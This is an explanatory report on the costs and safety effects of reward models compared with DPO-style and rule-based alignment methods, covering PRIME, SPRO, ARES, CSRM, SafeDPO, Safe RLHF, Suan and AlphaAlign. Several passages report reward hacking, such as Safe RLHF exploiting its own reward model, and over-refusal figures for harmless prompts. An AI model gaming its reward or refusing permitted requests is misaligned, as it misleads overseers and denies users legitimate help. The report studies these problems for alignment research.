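Without a learned scorer, generating the rollouts took most of the time, 53 percent in one experiment and 72 percent in the other. PRIME made each step 28 percent longer according to Cui and colleagues' timings, although their text gives 24 percent. Nearly all the extra time went into training the PRM, which took about as long as training the policy, as expected for two models of the same size processing the same text.

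For the same reason, a PRM that trains during the run needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter instead of two, so an 8-billion-parameter version would take 128 GB.

Cui and colleagues argue that PRIME's benefits outweigh its overhead. PRIME reached the same training reward as RLOO in 40 percent as many steps. Each step took 1.28 times as long, so PRIME needed about half the total time. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0 percent on seven mathematics and programming tests, compared with 36.9 percent for RLOO.

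Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about PRIME's total computing time. In their experiments, PRIME steps took 3.9 times as long as GRPO steps. They also report that their own method, SPRO, needed 29 percent of GRPO's GPU hours and 15 percent of PRIME's to reach equivalent performance. If both figures refer to the same level of performance, PRIME needed nearly twice as many GPU hours as GRPO.

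Each team was promoting its own method, and the setups differed. The discrepancy may come partly from the policy update, which took five times as long under PRIME as under GRPO in the later experiment but the same time under both in the earlier one. Wu and colleagues argue that an additional model takes up GPU memory and forces smaller batches. Cui and colleagues moved the other models out of GPU memory while the PRM trained, which may have avoided the problem. PRIME's overhead evidently depends on how developers implement it, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for other systems.

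Neither experiment timed a frozen reward model, so the times given here are rough estimates. A training update takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a scoring pass takes about two. A frozen reward model the size of the policy should therefore take about a third as long as the update, or 53 seconds in the RLOO run and 25 seconds in the GRPO run. This would lengthen a step by about 10 percent in both runs.

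A larger scorer takes proportionally more computation. Ding and colleagues scored the rollouts of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a frozen 7-billion-parameter PRM, and each training step took 73 percent longer. By the same arithmetic, one pass through that PRM takes about 1.6 times as many operations as the policy's update.

### Process rewards without a second network

SPRO removes PRIME's extra network and computes the process reward from the policy itself. It adds up how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write each token so far, then compares that total with the average for other rollouts of the same prompt at the same position. Both models are already in memory, so SPRO needs no more memory than GRPO. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy in mathematics and programming was 12.9 percent higher with SPRO than with GRPO and 7.2 percent higher than with PRIME.

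This reward does not judge the steps independently, because a token scores well under SPRO when earlier training made it more likely. The argument for the reward is that if a policy is close to the best possible one, its probabilities must already reflect which tokens are good. But if the outcome reward had favored refusals that come after a harmful plan, the policy would have become more likely to write such plans, and SPRO would then reward the plan's tokens as well. SPRO saves memory, but it gives up an independent check that might have caught this safety mistake.

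### Keeping the reward model at lower cost

Developers can also keep the reward model but reduce the memory it takes, for example by having it share weights with the reference model. The software can turn the reference model into a reward model by switching on an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies a larger network. A typical adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 42 million parameters and takes 0.08 GB when frozen. In the GRPO example, total memory would fall from 160 to 144.1 GB, almost the same as with no reward model.

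If the policy and the critic are adapters too, the whole PPO setup takes about 17 GB instead of 288 GB, not counting activations and cache. However, a policy may learn less when only its adapter is trained than when all its weights are. Sharing the network also saves no computing time, since each response must still pass through it once as the reference model and once as the reward model.

Offloading works because the models don't all run at the same time. DeepSeek's training system generates the rollouts, scores them and then updates the policy. After each phase, it moves the models it has just used to ordinary memory or disk. With an 8-billion-parameter policy under GRPO, the update needs 128 GB, while the reference and reward models together need only 32 GB during scoring. The peak is therefore 128 GB with or without the reward model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model would raise the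 peak to 156 GB, compared with 284 GB if everything stayed loaded.

Moving the models usually takes little time. At 25 GB per second, a 16 GB model loads in less than a second, while the training steps in the table above take several minutes.

A separate scoring server spreads the cost over several training runs. Ding and colleagues ran their PRM on eight GPUs and found that sharing it among three training runs instead of one added only about three seconds to each step. They consider the additional time acceptable, but time per step leaves out the server's hardware. If each training run also had eight GPUs of its own, the cost per step would compare as follows:

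| Setup | Seconds per step | GPU-seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| No PRM | 46.8 | 374 |
| PRM server for one run | 80.8 | 1,293 |
| PRM server shared by three runs | 84.0 | 896 |

Sharing reduces GPU time by about 30 percent, but each run still uses 2.4 times as much as it would without a PRM. The increase is this large because the PRM is almost five times larger than the policy. A smaller PRM would add much less GPU time.

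Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a policy with 175 billion parameters, using a reward model with only 6 billion. The reward model took 12 GB, less than half a percent of the 2,800 GB that the policy would need under the 16-byte rule. Developers can also compress the reward model. At four bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model fits in 4 GB, though compression can make its scores less accurate.

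### Why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three reasons:

1. General reasoning doesn't divide clearly into small steps.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale.
3. A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

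The paper concludes that PRMs are good at ranking finished responses and guiding searches, but that their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computing they required. It gives no timings for this comparison. It adds that the failure doesn't prove that PRMs can't work.

The main one of the three reasons is unreliability, which DeepSeek considered equally a problem with reward models that score answers. None of the three concerns the memory needed to hold a frozen model. For mathematics, programming and logic, DeepSeek rejected both kinds of learned scorer and used rules instead. The rules need no GPU memory, but running them can be slow, for example when testing a program, so DeepSeek's system runs them while other work is under way.

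DeepSeek kept learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no such rules were available. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, each of which another DeepSeek model had compared four times. This model has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes 1.3 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 17 GPUs with 80 GB each. DeepSeek used the helpfulness model in a training run on 512 GPUs.

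DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, but the safety model gives one score to the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek rejected step-by-step scoring for mathematics but let the content of the reasoning affect the safety reward. This can put the same kind of pressure on the reasoning that made Google's test model less open about its reward hacking.

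To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards from the learned scorers only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward had kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming.

DeepSeek's experience is evidence against using process reward models when a program can check the answer, but only weak evidence against using reward models in safety training, because DeepSeek used one there.

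### Reusing and checking a stored model

A stored reward model can train several policies, rank responses after training, or help monitor a finished system, so the work of labeling data and training the model is spread over several uses. Preference pairs alone provide judgments only on the responses they contain.

A frozen reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, which limits its reuse. Cui and colleagues tested this by measuring how well their PRMs distinguished correct from incorrect solutions during training. A PRM trained beforehand on 500,000 additional examples and then frozen started out accurate but gradually got worse. PRMs that kept training on the policy's latest solutions became more accurate. The version that started as a plain copy of the policy's starting model produced the best policy, so training a special PRM beforehand didn't help.

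An advantage of a separate scorer, as the same experiment illustrates, is that developers can test it directly. They can measure its accuracy during training and stop or retrain it when its judgments deteriorate. If they watched only the reward, they could mistake high scores from a failing scorer for improvement in the policy.

### Repairing a reward model

ARES, a method from Amazon and Stony Brook University, makes such tests systematic. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, use a language model to write disguised harmful requests, each with one harmful and one safe response. A judge model rates how harmful the policy's own response is, and the reward model scores the responses. The results fall into three groups:

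| Failure | Policy's own response | Reward model | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Safe | Scores a harmful response highly | Reward model |
| Type B | Harmful | Gives it a low score | Policy |
| Type C | Harmful | Gives it a high score | Both |

The researchers first retrain the reward model on Type A and Type C failures. They mix in general examples and harmless requests that sound suspicious, so that the reward model doesn't just learn to favor refusals. They then use the repaired model to train the policy on Type B and Type C requests. They repair the reward model first because a faulty one would keep rewarding the behavior that the policy training is supposed to remove.

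Type A failures are the best reason to test the reward model separately. The policy behaves safely, so tests of its responses would find nothing wrong. But if later training led the policy to produce the harmful response, the reward model would reinforce it.

Liang and colleagues report that ARES made the policy substantially safer without reducing its general abilities. Their policy had only 1.7 billion parameters and their reward model 4 billion, so the result may not hold for large systems. The repair also needs a model to write the requests, a filter to check them and a judge to rate the responses.

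A method without a reward model still needs judgments from a source such as a rule or a set of preference pairs, and mistakes there can also teach a policy the wrong behavior. Such a method does avoid having to repair a reward model, which Liang and colleagues describe as a possible "single point of failure" when it is imperfect. But developers can at least test a stored reward model for mistakes on new responses before the policy learns to exploit them.

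### Changing the rules without retraining

Safety rules also change, for example when a company enters a country with different laws or a medical service needs to allow discussions that a children's app should refuse. An ordinary reward model has its rules built into its weights, so changing them requires collecting new labels, retraining the reward model and then training the policy again.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built a reward model called CSRM. It takes a written safety policy, the conversation and the latest response as input, and the reward comes from the probabilities it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe". CSRM is faster than judge models that write out reasoning about the rules, because it assigns these probabilities directly.

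To teach CSRM to follow the rules as written, the researchers kept real conversations and changed the rules that applied to them. For example, they added a rule that made a safe response unsafe, or removed the rule that an unsafe response had broken. They also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule, and kept each pair only if a statistical test showed with 95 percent confidence that the stricter version caught more than 95 percent of what the lenient one caught. None of this required new human labels. The researchers checked 100 of the pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85.

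CSRM reached an F1 score of 94.6 percent on CoSApien but only 75.8 percent on DynaBench. Both tests vary the safety rules, and F1 balances missed violations against false alarms. CSRM can therefore adapt to new rules, but developers would need to test it on their own rules before relying on it.

Jiang and colleagues also claim that ordinary safety classifiers and deliberating judges can't serve as rewards because their probabilities are either too extreme or too flat to guide a policy. SARA is a counterexample, since Zhou and colleagues used a safety classifier's probabilities as rewards and the policy became much safer. It is more plausible to claim only that graded scores help a policy tell a borderline response from a serious violation, which can reduce over-refusal. Policies trained with CSRM balanced helpfulness and safety better than those trained with the alternatives in the study.

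When the rules change, developers with a configurable reward model don't need new labels or a new reward model, but the policy still has the old rules in its weights. They must either retrain the policy under the new rules or use the reward model to filter its responses.

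## Can direct preference optimization match a reward model on safety?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can make a model about as safe as reinforcement learning with a reward model, at least on the dataset where researchers have compared the two most closely. But the safest DPO method in that comparison refused about four times as many harmless requests. DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, and in another study it was less safe than a version that collected new responses during training and ranked them with a reward model.

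### Removing the reward model from the objective

DPO rests on a piece of algebra that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It begins with the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to find the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × drift from the reference model

The drift is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the policy writes, and the number β sets how heavily it counts. For each prompt, the policy that reaches the maximum is

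π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π* maximizes the objective because the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the drift of π from π*. Drift is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Suppose the poisonous-gas request has only two possible responses, a refusal with a reward of 1 and a recipe with a reward of 0. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If β is 0.5, the numerators are 0.6 × e² = 4.43 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so Z is 4.83 and the best policy refuses 92 percent of the time. With a smaller β, the best policy could move further from the reference model and would almost always refuse.

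The next step is to solve the same formula for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

In the example, the refusal's reward is 0.21 + 0.79 = 1 and the recipe's is −0.79 + 0.79 = 0. For a real model nobody can compute Z, because it covers every text the model could write. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

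P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π*(B)/π_ref(B)))

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The reward model has dropped out. DPO puts the policy in place of π* and adjusts it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of P. Researchers call β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the implicit reward of a response.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a labeler preferred a refusal to an evasive half-answer. The first two columns below give the policy's log probabilities for the two texts. They are large negative numbers because each text has many tokens.

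| | Refusal | Half-answer | Gap in implicit reward | P(refusal preferred) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −38 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| After one possible run | −40 | −46 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| After another possible run | −44 | −60 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the gap is zero. In the first run, the refusal's log-probability rises by 2 and the half-answer's falls by 8, so the gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The second run has the lowest loss, even though the refusal is about seven times less likely than at the start. The loss depends only on the gap, so DPO can reduce it while making the good response less likely.

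In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs have the same optimal policy. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, point out that real training rarely reaches that optimum, so the size and direction of individual updates matter more. We therefore can't conclude from the shared optimum whether DPO is as safe in practice.

### What DPO keeps in memory

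DPO needs the policy and the reference model during training, which takes 144 GB for 8-billion-parameter models, the same as GRPO without a reward model. The pairs never change, so developers can run the reference model once, save its log-probability for each response and unload it. For 27,000 pairs, they would store 54,000 numbers, or about 0.2 MB. A variant called SimPO needs no reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *BSO*.

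DPO also saves computing time because the policy doesn't generate rollouts during training. Generating them took more than half the time of each step in the timed reinforcement-learning runs. Cherednichenko and Klypa used DPO to train models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on a single 96 GB GPU, using adapters and compressing the model weights to four bits.

Direct preference optimization still needs judged pairs before training, and STAIR and COMPASS used a language model to judge them. Any mistakes in its judgments stay in the pairs.

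### A score for every token

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward of a response is the sum of the implicit rewards of its tokens. PRIME uses these token values as rewards, and the sum of the values in a step gives that step's score.

Yuan and colleagues used this property to build a process reward model (PRM) without step labels. They trained a language model to tell good responses from bad ones, using the implicit reward as the score for the whole response. Training can use either DPO on pairs of responses or a standard classification loss on single responses labeled right or wrong. The trained model can then score each step. Zheng and colleagues use "implicit PRM" more broadly, for any PRM that infers step scores without step labels.

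Yuan and colleagues also proved what these scores mean. The sum of the token scores up to the end of a step equals

β ln(average of e^(r/β) over the continuations the reference model would write)

where r is the model's own score for each finished response. This is a kind of average that always lies between the mean reward of the continuations and the highest one. The reward for a single step is the change in this value from the step before.

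Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used them to choose among solutions that three other models had written. The DPO version's choices were correct 50.4 percent of the time, and the classification version's were correct 48.4 percent of the time. A PRM trained on the same problems with Math-Shepherd's continuation labels reached 47.8 percent and took 38.8 times as much computing to produce as the classification version. Further training on step labels didn't improve the implicit PRM, though they caution that their step labels were noisy.

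A good implicit PRM can be a poor policy. The DPO version solved 25.8 percent of the problems when used as a policy, compared with 45.2 percent for the model it started from. The version trained with KTO, a relative of DPO that does not need preference pairs, solved slightly more problems than the starting model but was the worst PRM. A developer who wants both good answers and good step scores may therefore need separate models.

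The formula also shows why implicit PRMs share the weakness of continuation labels in safety training. Suppose a refusal has a reward of 1 and a recipe has a reward of 0. The policy has just worked out the proportions for the gas, and seven of eight continuations from there end in a refusal. With β at 0.05, as in these experiments, the score after that step is 0.993. If only one of the eight refused, the score would still be 0.896. If nearly all continuations refused before the harmful step, the step lowers the score by less than 0.01 when seven of eight still refuse after it. Yuan and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics, where such steps are less of a problem.

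PRIME keeps training its implicit PRM on the policy's rollouts during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME first discards prompts whose rollouts were all right or all wrong. It then compares each remaining rollout with the average of the others in its group. If two of four rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an outcome credit of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. The PRM's token scores then raise or lower the credit for parts of the text.

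PRIME doesn't require step labels, but it still has to keep the process reward model in memory. In safety training, it would probably also need a judge model to check the answers.

### Comparing single steps

Step-level DPO applies the loss to two possible next steps. Let s stand for the prompt and the steps so far, a⁺ for the better next step and a⁻ for the worse one. The loss is

−ln σ(β ln(π(a⁺|s)/π_ref(a⁺|s)) − β ln(π(a⁻|s)/π_ref(a⁻|s)))

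For the gas request, s might include a first step describing what the user wants. The better continuation covers who could be hurt, and the worse one covers which products react. If training has raised the log-probability of the better continuation by 1.5 and lowered that of the worse one by 2.5, the gap is 0.1 × (1.5 + 2.5) = 0.4 and the loss is 0.51.

Ordinary DPO compares two full responses. If the preferred response contains a harmful plan before its refusal, DPO tends to make the plan more likely along with the refusal. Step-level DPO can avoid this, but only if the labeler marks the plan as bad. STAIR labels steps by the answers they lead to, and its step-level pairs improved safety only slightly over full-response pairs.

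Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, keep the full responses but weight their parts differently, focusing on the most problematic ones. They argue that ordinary safety training, including DPO, teaches models to reject harmful prompts without reasoning about them, which leaves models open to disguised requests. According to Capital One's summary of the work, *Alignment-weighted DPO*, when the researchers switched off neurons critical for reasoning, the model reasoned much worse but stayed about as safe. This suggests that its refusals on those tests didn't depend on much reasoning.

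### From Safe RLHF to SafeDPO

DPO on its own doesn't make a model safe, because labelers may prefer a harmful response that answers the question. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by training two scorers. A reward model measures helpfulness and a cost model measures harm, with positive costs for unsafe responses. The policy then trains with PPO on

helpfulness − λ × cost

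The weight λ rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it is low. Suppose a recipe has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of −2. Each response's score is its helpfulness minus λ times its cost, so the recipe scores higher at λ = 0.2 (2.2 to 1.4) and the refusal scores higher at λ = 1 (3 to −1).

If every model has 8 billion parameters, Safe RLHF needs at least 304 GB of memory for the policy, critic, reference model and two scorers. DPO needs 160 GB less because it doesn't use the critic, which takes 128 GB, or the scorers, which together take only 32 GB.

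Later methods removed parts of this system:

| Method | Learned scorers | How the policy trains |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward and cost models, in use throughout | PPO, with λ changing during training |
| C-DPO | Reward and cost models, to relabel pairs and check the policy | DPO, repeated for different values of λ |
| MoCAN | Reward and cost models, to build pairs | DPO, after λ has been calculated once |
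| SACPO | None | DPO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety |
| SafeDPO | None | One round of DPO on rearranged pairs |

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced C-DPO, a variant of DPO that still depends on reward models. Developers must first train a reward function and a cost function, as in Safe RLHF.

SafeDPO replaces the cost model with a yes-or-no safety label on each response. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with pairs in which labelers chose the more helpful response, and use the safety labels to rearrange them:

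| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keep the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap, so that the safe response is preferred |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop the pair |

Kim and colleagues derived these rules by giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. This makes e^(r/β) zero in the formula for the best policy, so that policy never produces an unsafe response. Safe RLHF instead limits only the average cost. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 5 have an average cost of −1.3, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response is unsafe.

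The guarantee assumes that the safety labels are correct and that training reaches the optimum. It also requires the reference model to give nonzero probability to a safe response for every prompt, a condition that is easy to meet because a refusal counts as safe.

SafeDPO can also subtract a margin Δ from the implicit reward gap whenever a pair has one safe and one unsafe response. This keeps the updates strong even after the policy has learned to prefer the safe response. At a gap of 1, plain DPO applies 27 percent of the largest possible update. With Δ = 10, the setting in the main tests, SafeDPO applies more than 99.9 percent. The margin doesn't change the theoretical optimum, but Kim and colleagues found that Δ = 50 made the model less helpful.

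### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset with about 27,000 pairs for training and 3,000 for testing. They trained Safe RLHF and the DPO variants from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They used a learned cost model to count harmless responses and a learned reward model to rate helpfulness. On the helpfulness scale, the starting model scores 0 and a model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

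| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 10.0 |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 50.5% | 9.0 |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 1.0 |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 4.9 |

Removing the pairs with an unsafe preferred response helped only a little. SafeDPO keeps many of these pairs and reverses them, so the policy also learns to avoid unsafe responses that had been preferred. Adding the margin to the other variants didn't make them as safe as SafeDPO. Five models trained with SafeDPO, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, gave harmless responses 95.5 to 97.9 percent of the time.

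Two further tests compared SafeDPO with Safe RLHF. In one, five people rated two responses from each model to 100 questions. The other used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Measure | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rated safe by people | 93.2% | 94.3% |
| Rated helpful by people | 49.7% | 49.9% |
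| Harmless responses to unsafe XSTest prompts | 84.5% | 100% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 3.2% | 12.4% |

The human ratings of SafeDPO and Safe RLHF are practically equal. On XSTest, SafeDPO avoided 31 harmful responses that Safe RLHF gave, but it fully or partly refused 31 harmless prompts, compared with eight for Safe RLHF. SACPO, which also uses no reward model during training, did about as well as Safe RLHF, with 86 percent harmless responses and 2.4 percent refusals. Kim and colleagues tested SACPO's published model, so its training may have differed in other ways.

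The choice of evaluator can reverse the ranking. When Kim and colleagues scored the models with a reward model almost identical to the one used to train Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF got 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3. The lead disappeared when independent evaluators scored the models. Safe RLHF had learned to exploit its own reward model, a form of reward hacking that DPO avoids because it doesn't train against a separate reward model.

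The comparison between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is the best direct evidence that preference training can match a reward model on safety, but it comes from SafeDPO's developers. They had to reduce Safe RLHF's batch size to fit it into memory, which may have weakened Safe RLHF's performance.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, BSO, subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe response and derives a family of losses that includes SafeDPO's. In SafeDPO, the weight on a pair levels off when the policy strongly favors the wrong response, while in their preferred loss it keeps growing. They report that BSO was both safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The result depended on careful tuning. A moderate penalty worked best, and putting much more weight on the safety pairs made both safety and helpfulness collapse.

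### When good responses become less likely

DPO's loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as in the second run of the refusal example. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that preferred responses became much less likely in Gemma-2, an open model from Google, under both DPO and SafeDPO. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be unhelpful refusals or incoherent answers that no labeler has seen.

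Suan, their alternative, has two terms. The first favors the preferred response but pushes only weakly once the policy already finds it more likely. The second pulls the probability of each response back toward the reference model:

ln cosh(½ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)))

In the second run, the refusal's log-probability fell by 2 and the half-answer's by 22. The terms are 0.43 and 10.3, which add 1.07 to the loss at a weight of 0.1. The first term of the loss is almost zero because the policy already prefers the refusal by a wide margin. Suan would therefore raise the probability of both texts, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap between them.

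Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight open models on the safety dataset used for SafeDPO. The table shows their average results. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look harmful. A judge model rated helpfulness on AlpacaEval from 1 to 5.

| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for safety | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
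| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

IPO, an older variant, aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. It refused few harmless requests but prevented far less harm. Suan gave more than twice as many harmful answers as DPO but refused only an eighth as many harmless requests. The better choice depends on the product, since a general assistant could hardly refuse a third of its borderline requests.

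SafeDPO did worse here than in its developers' tests, where people found it as helpful as Safe RLHF. Cherednichenko and Klypa list a learning rate 200 times the one Kim and colleagues used. Adapters usually need a higher rate than full models, but this one may still have been too high for SafeDPO's strong updates. The study didn't include a model trained with a reward model, so it can't show whether Suan would match one.

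Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute part of the problem to the model understanding one response in a preference pair, preferred or rejected, better than the other. Their method adjusts the update strength separately for each response, and they report better safety with competitive general abilities.

### When the policy outgrows its data

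The main weakness of DPO is that its preference pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. For example, a dataset might contrast refusals with plain recipes for a toxic gas. After some training, the policy might stop writing plain recipes but present the same instructions as a short story. If no pair contains such a story, DPO has no direct way to correct it. A reward model could score the story as soon as the policy wrote it, though perhaps wrongly.

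Xu and colleagues raised this problem, known as distribution shift, in 2024. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on safety in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. They compared DPO on fixed pairs with an online version, in which the policy wrote new responses during each pass through the data and a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. Both versions use DPO, so the comparison isolates the value of generating and ranking new responses.

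The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over three sets of prompts and two safety classifiers. The last column gives the amount of computation for a 7-billion-parameter model, relative to plain fine-tuning. The third row is a method proposed by Deng and colleagues that requires less computation.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
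| Plain fine-tuning | 28.0% | 25.0% | 25.6% | 1 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 25.8% | 25.7% | 10.8% | 2.0 |
| DPO on reranked pairs | 21.4% | 24.7% | 7.2% | 2.1 |
| Online DPO with a reward model | 17.1% | 22.6% | 4.8% | 688 |

Online training was the safest method for every model. Compared with fixed pairs, it cut harmful responses by about a third for the smaller Llama model and by more than half for Qwen. The larger Llama model improved less, perhaps because its reward model was smaller than the policy. The Qwen figures need some caution because the paper reports averages of 22.4 and 5.9 percent, but its individual results average 25.6 and 7.2, and the results for fixed and reranked pairs are identical on one set of prompts.

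The 688-fold figure includes generating the new responses, so it doesn't measure the compute needed just to store a reward model. It also depends heavily on how many responses the policy generates. In the RLOO run that Cui and colleagues timed, a whole training step took only 3.4 times as long as the policy update alone. Online training can therefore use far less compute than this experiment suggests, though it will still use more than DPO on fixed pairs.

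One remedy is to build new preference pairs after each round of training from the improved policy's responses. STAIR did this using the policy's own ratings of its responses. Self-rating removes the need for a separate reward model, but a policy that misjudges a disguised harmful request may also misjudge its own answer to it.

Deng and colleagues' less compute-intensive method has the policy write new responses once, before training, and then keeps updating their ranking. At each layer of the policy network, a linear classifier uses the internal state at a response's last token to estimate whether the response is safe, and a small additional component combines the estimates into a score. The difference between two responses' scores gives a confidence that the preferred one is safer. If the confidence is 0.8, the DPO loss for the original order is meant to get 80 percent of the weight and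 the loss for the reverse order 20 percent. The paper's formula reverses these weights, presumably by mistake, since that would train the policy toward the less safe response.

With plain DPO, 25.8 percent of the smaller Llama model's responses were harmful after training on the original pairs, and 22.9 percent after training on pairs built with this scorer. The full method, which adds reweighting, lowered the rate to 21.4 percent, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the new pairs. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the full method was barely safer than plain fine-tuning.

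Strictly speaking, the method still uses a reward model, because a learned scorer runs during every update. But for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifiers have only about 131,000 weights in total, so they take up less than a megabyte.

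## Can rules and written examples replace a learned reward model?

Rules and written examples can each replace only part of what a learned reward model does. A simple rule can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but the two main rule-based methods still use a learned scorer to keep answers useful or to judge the reasoning. Training on written examples needs no scorer, but the resulting models have been vulnerable to attacks on their reasoning.

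### AlphaAlign: a rule that looks for refusals

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from a different team than STAIR, reduces safety to a test that a program can run. Each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless, and a refusal counts as correct for a harmful prompt and wrong for a harmless one.

The prompt tells the model to reason about safety first and then answer, with tags around each part. The program checks the tags and searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The reward is

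harmful prompt: format + refusal

harmless prompt: format − refusal + helpfulness

The content of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, so this is an outcome reward with a format check. The helpfulness term comes from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a ready-made reward model. AlphaAlign compares its scores within a group of answers to the same prompt, and turns below-average scores into zero so that a mediocre answer loses nothing. Suppose four rollouts answer a harmless question about storing bleach, and the format and refusal terms are each worth 1:

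| Answer | Reward model's score | Helpfulness term | Format minus refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full advice | 5 | 1.34 | 1 | 2.34 |
| Short advice | 3 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Vague advice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AlphaAlign keeps a learned reward model in memory during training, although it uses the model only for harmless prompts. Because AlphaAlign trains with PPO, a reward model the size of the policy would take only about 6 percent of the memory.

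A variant called AlphaAlign-Zero uses only the rule, so it is reinforcement learning without a learned scorer. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-3B before the model had any instruction or safety training. They report a large gain in safety, and the model refused fewer harmless requests as training went on. In a separate test, they found that the helpfulness term was crucial for preserving general abilities and did not make the model less safe. The rule therefore seems to be enough to teach refusals, but the reward model helps preserve the model's general abilities.

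The training data consisted of 3,000 harmful prompts (half of them disguised), 3,000 ordinary prompts and the XSTest set. Nobody had to write example answers or label reasoning steps. Training used four 80 GB GPUs and produced substantial improvement in fewer than 200 steps.

The table shows results before and after training. PAIR is an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. WildGuardTest contains plain and disguised harmful requests.

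| Model | Successful PAIR attacks | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.7% → 4.6% | 31.6% → 6.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 10.8% → 0.6% | 14.0% → 2.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4% → 0.2% | 27.1% → 0.3% | 96.3% → 93.1% |

Over-refusal fell in the two smaller models but rose in the largest. Plain fine-tuning on refusals made the 7-billion-parameter model equally resistant to PAIR, but it then answered only 87.3 percent of the harmless requests. AlphaAlign raised the Qwen models' mathematics scores by 4.4 and 2.9 points but lowered Llama's by 8.3 points.

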